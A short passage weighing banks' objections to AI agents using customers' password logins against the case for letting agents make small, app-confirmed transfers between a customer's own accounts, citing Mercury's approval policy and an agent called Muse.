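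The banks have the better argument on password logins, because safer ways to share data exist and even the CFPB's 2024 rule kept customers' login details out of its connections. Their case is weaker on payments, because Mercury accepts payment requests from agents under an approval policy and corporate customers have long used software that moves money within limits. A large bank could start, for example, by letting agents transfer up to $100 between a customer's own accounts, with confirmation in the bank's app. That would have covered the missing $40 for the electricity bill without letting Muse pay a stranger.
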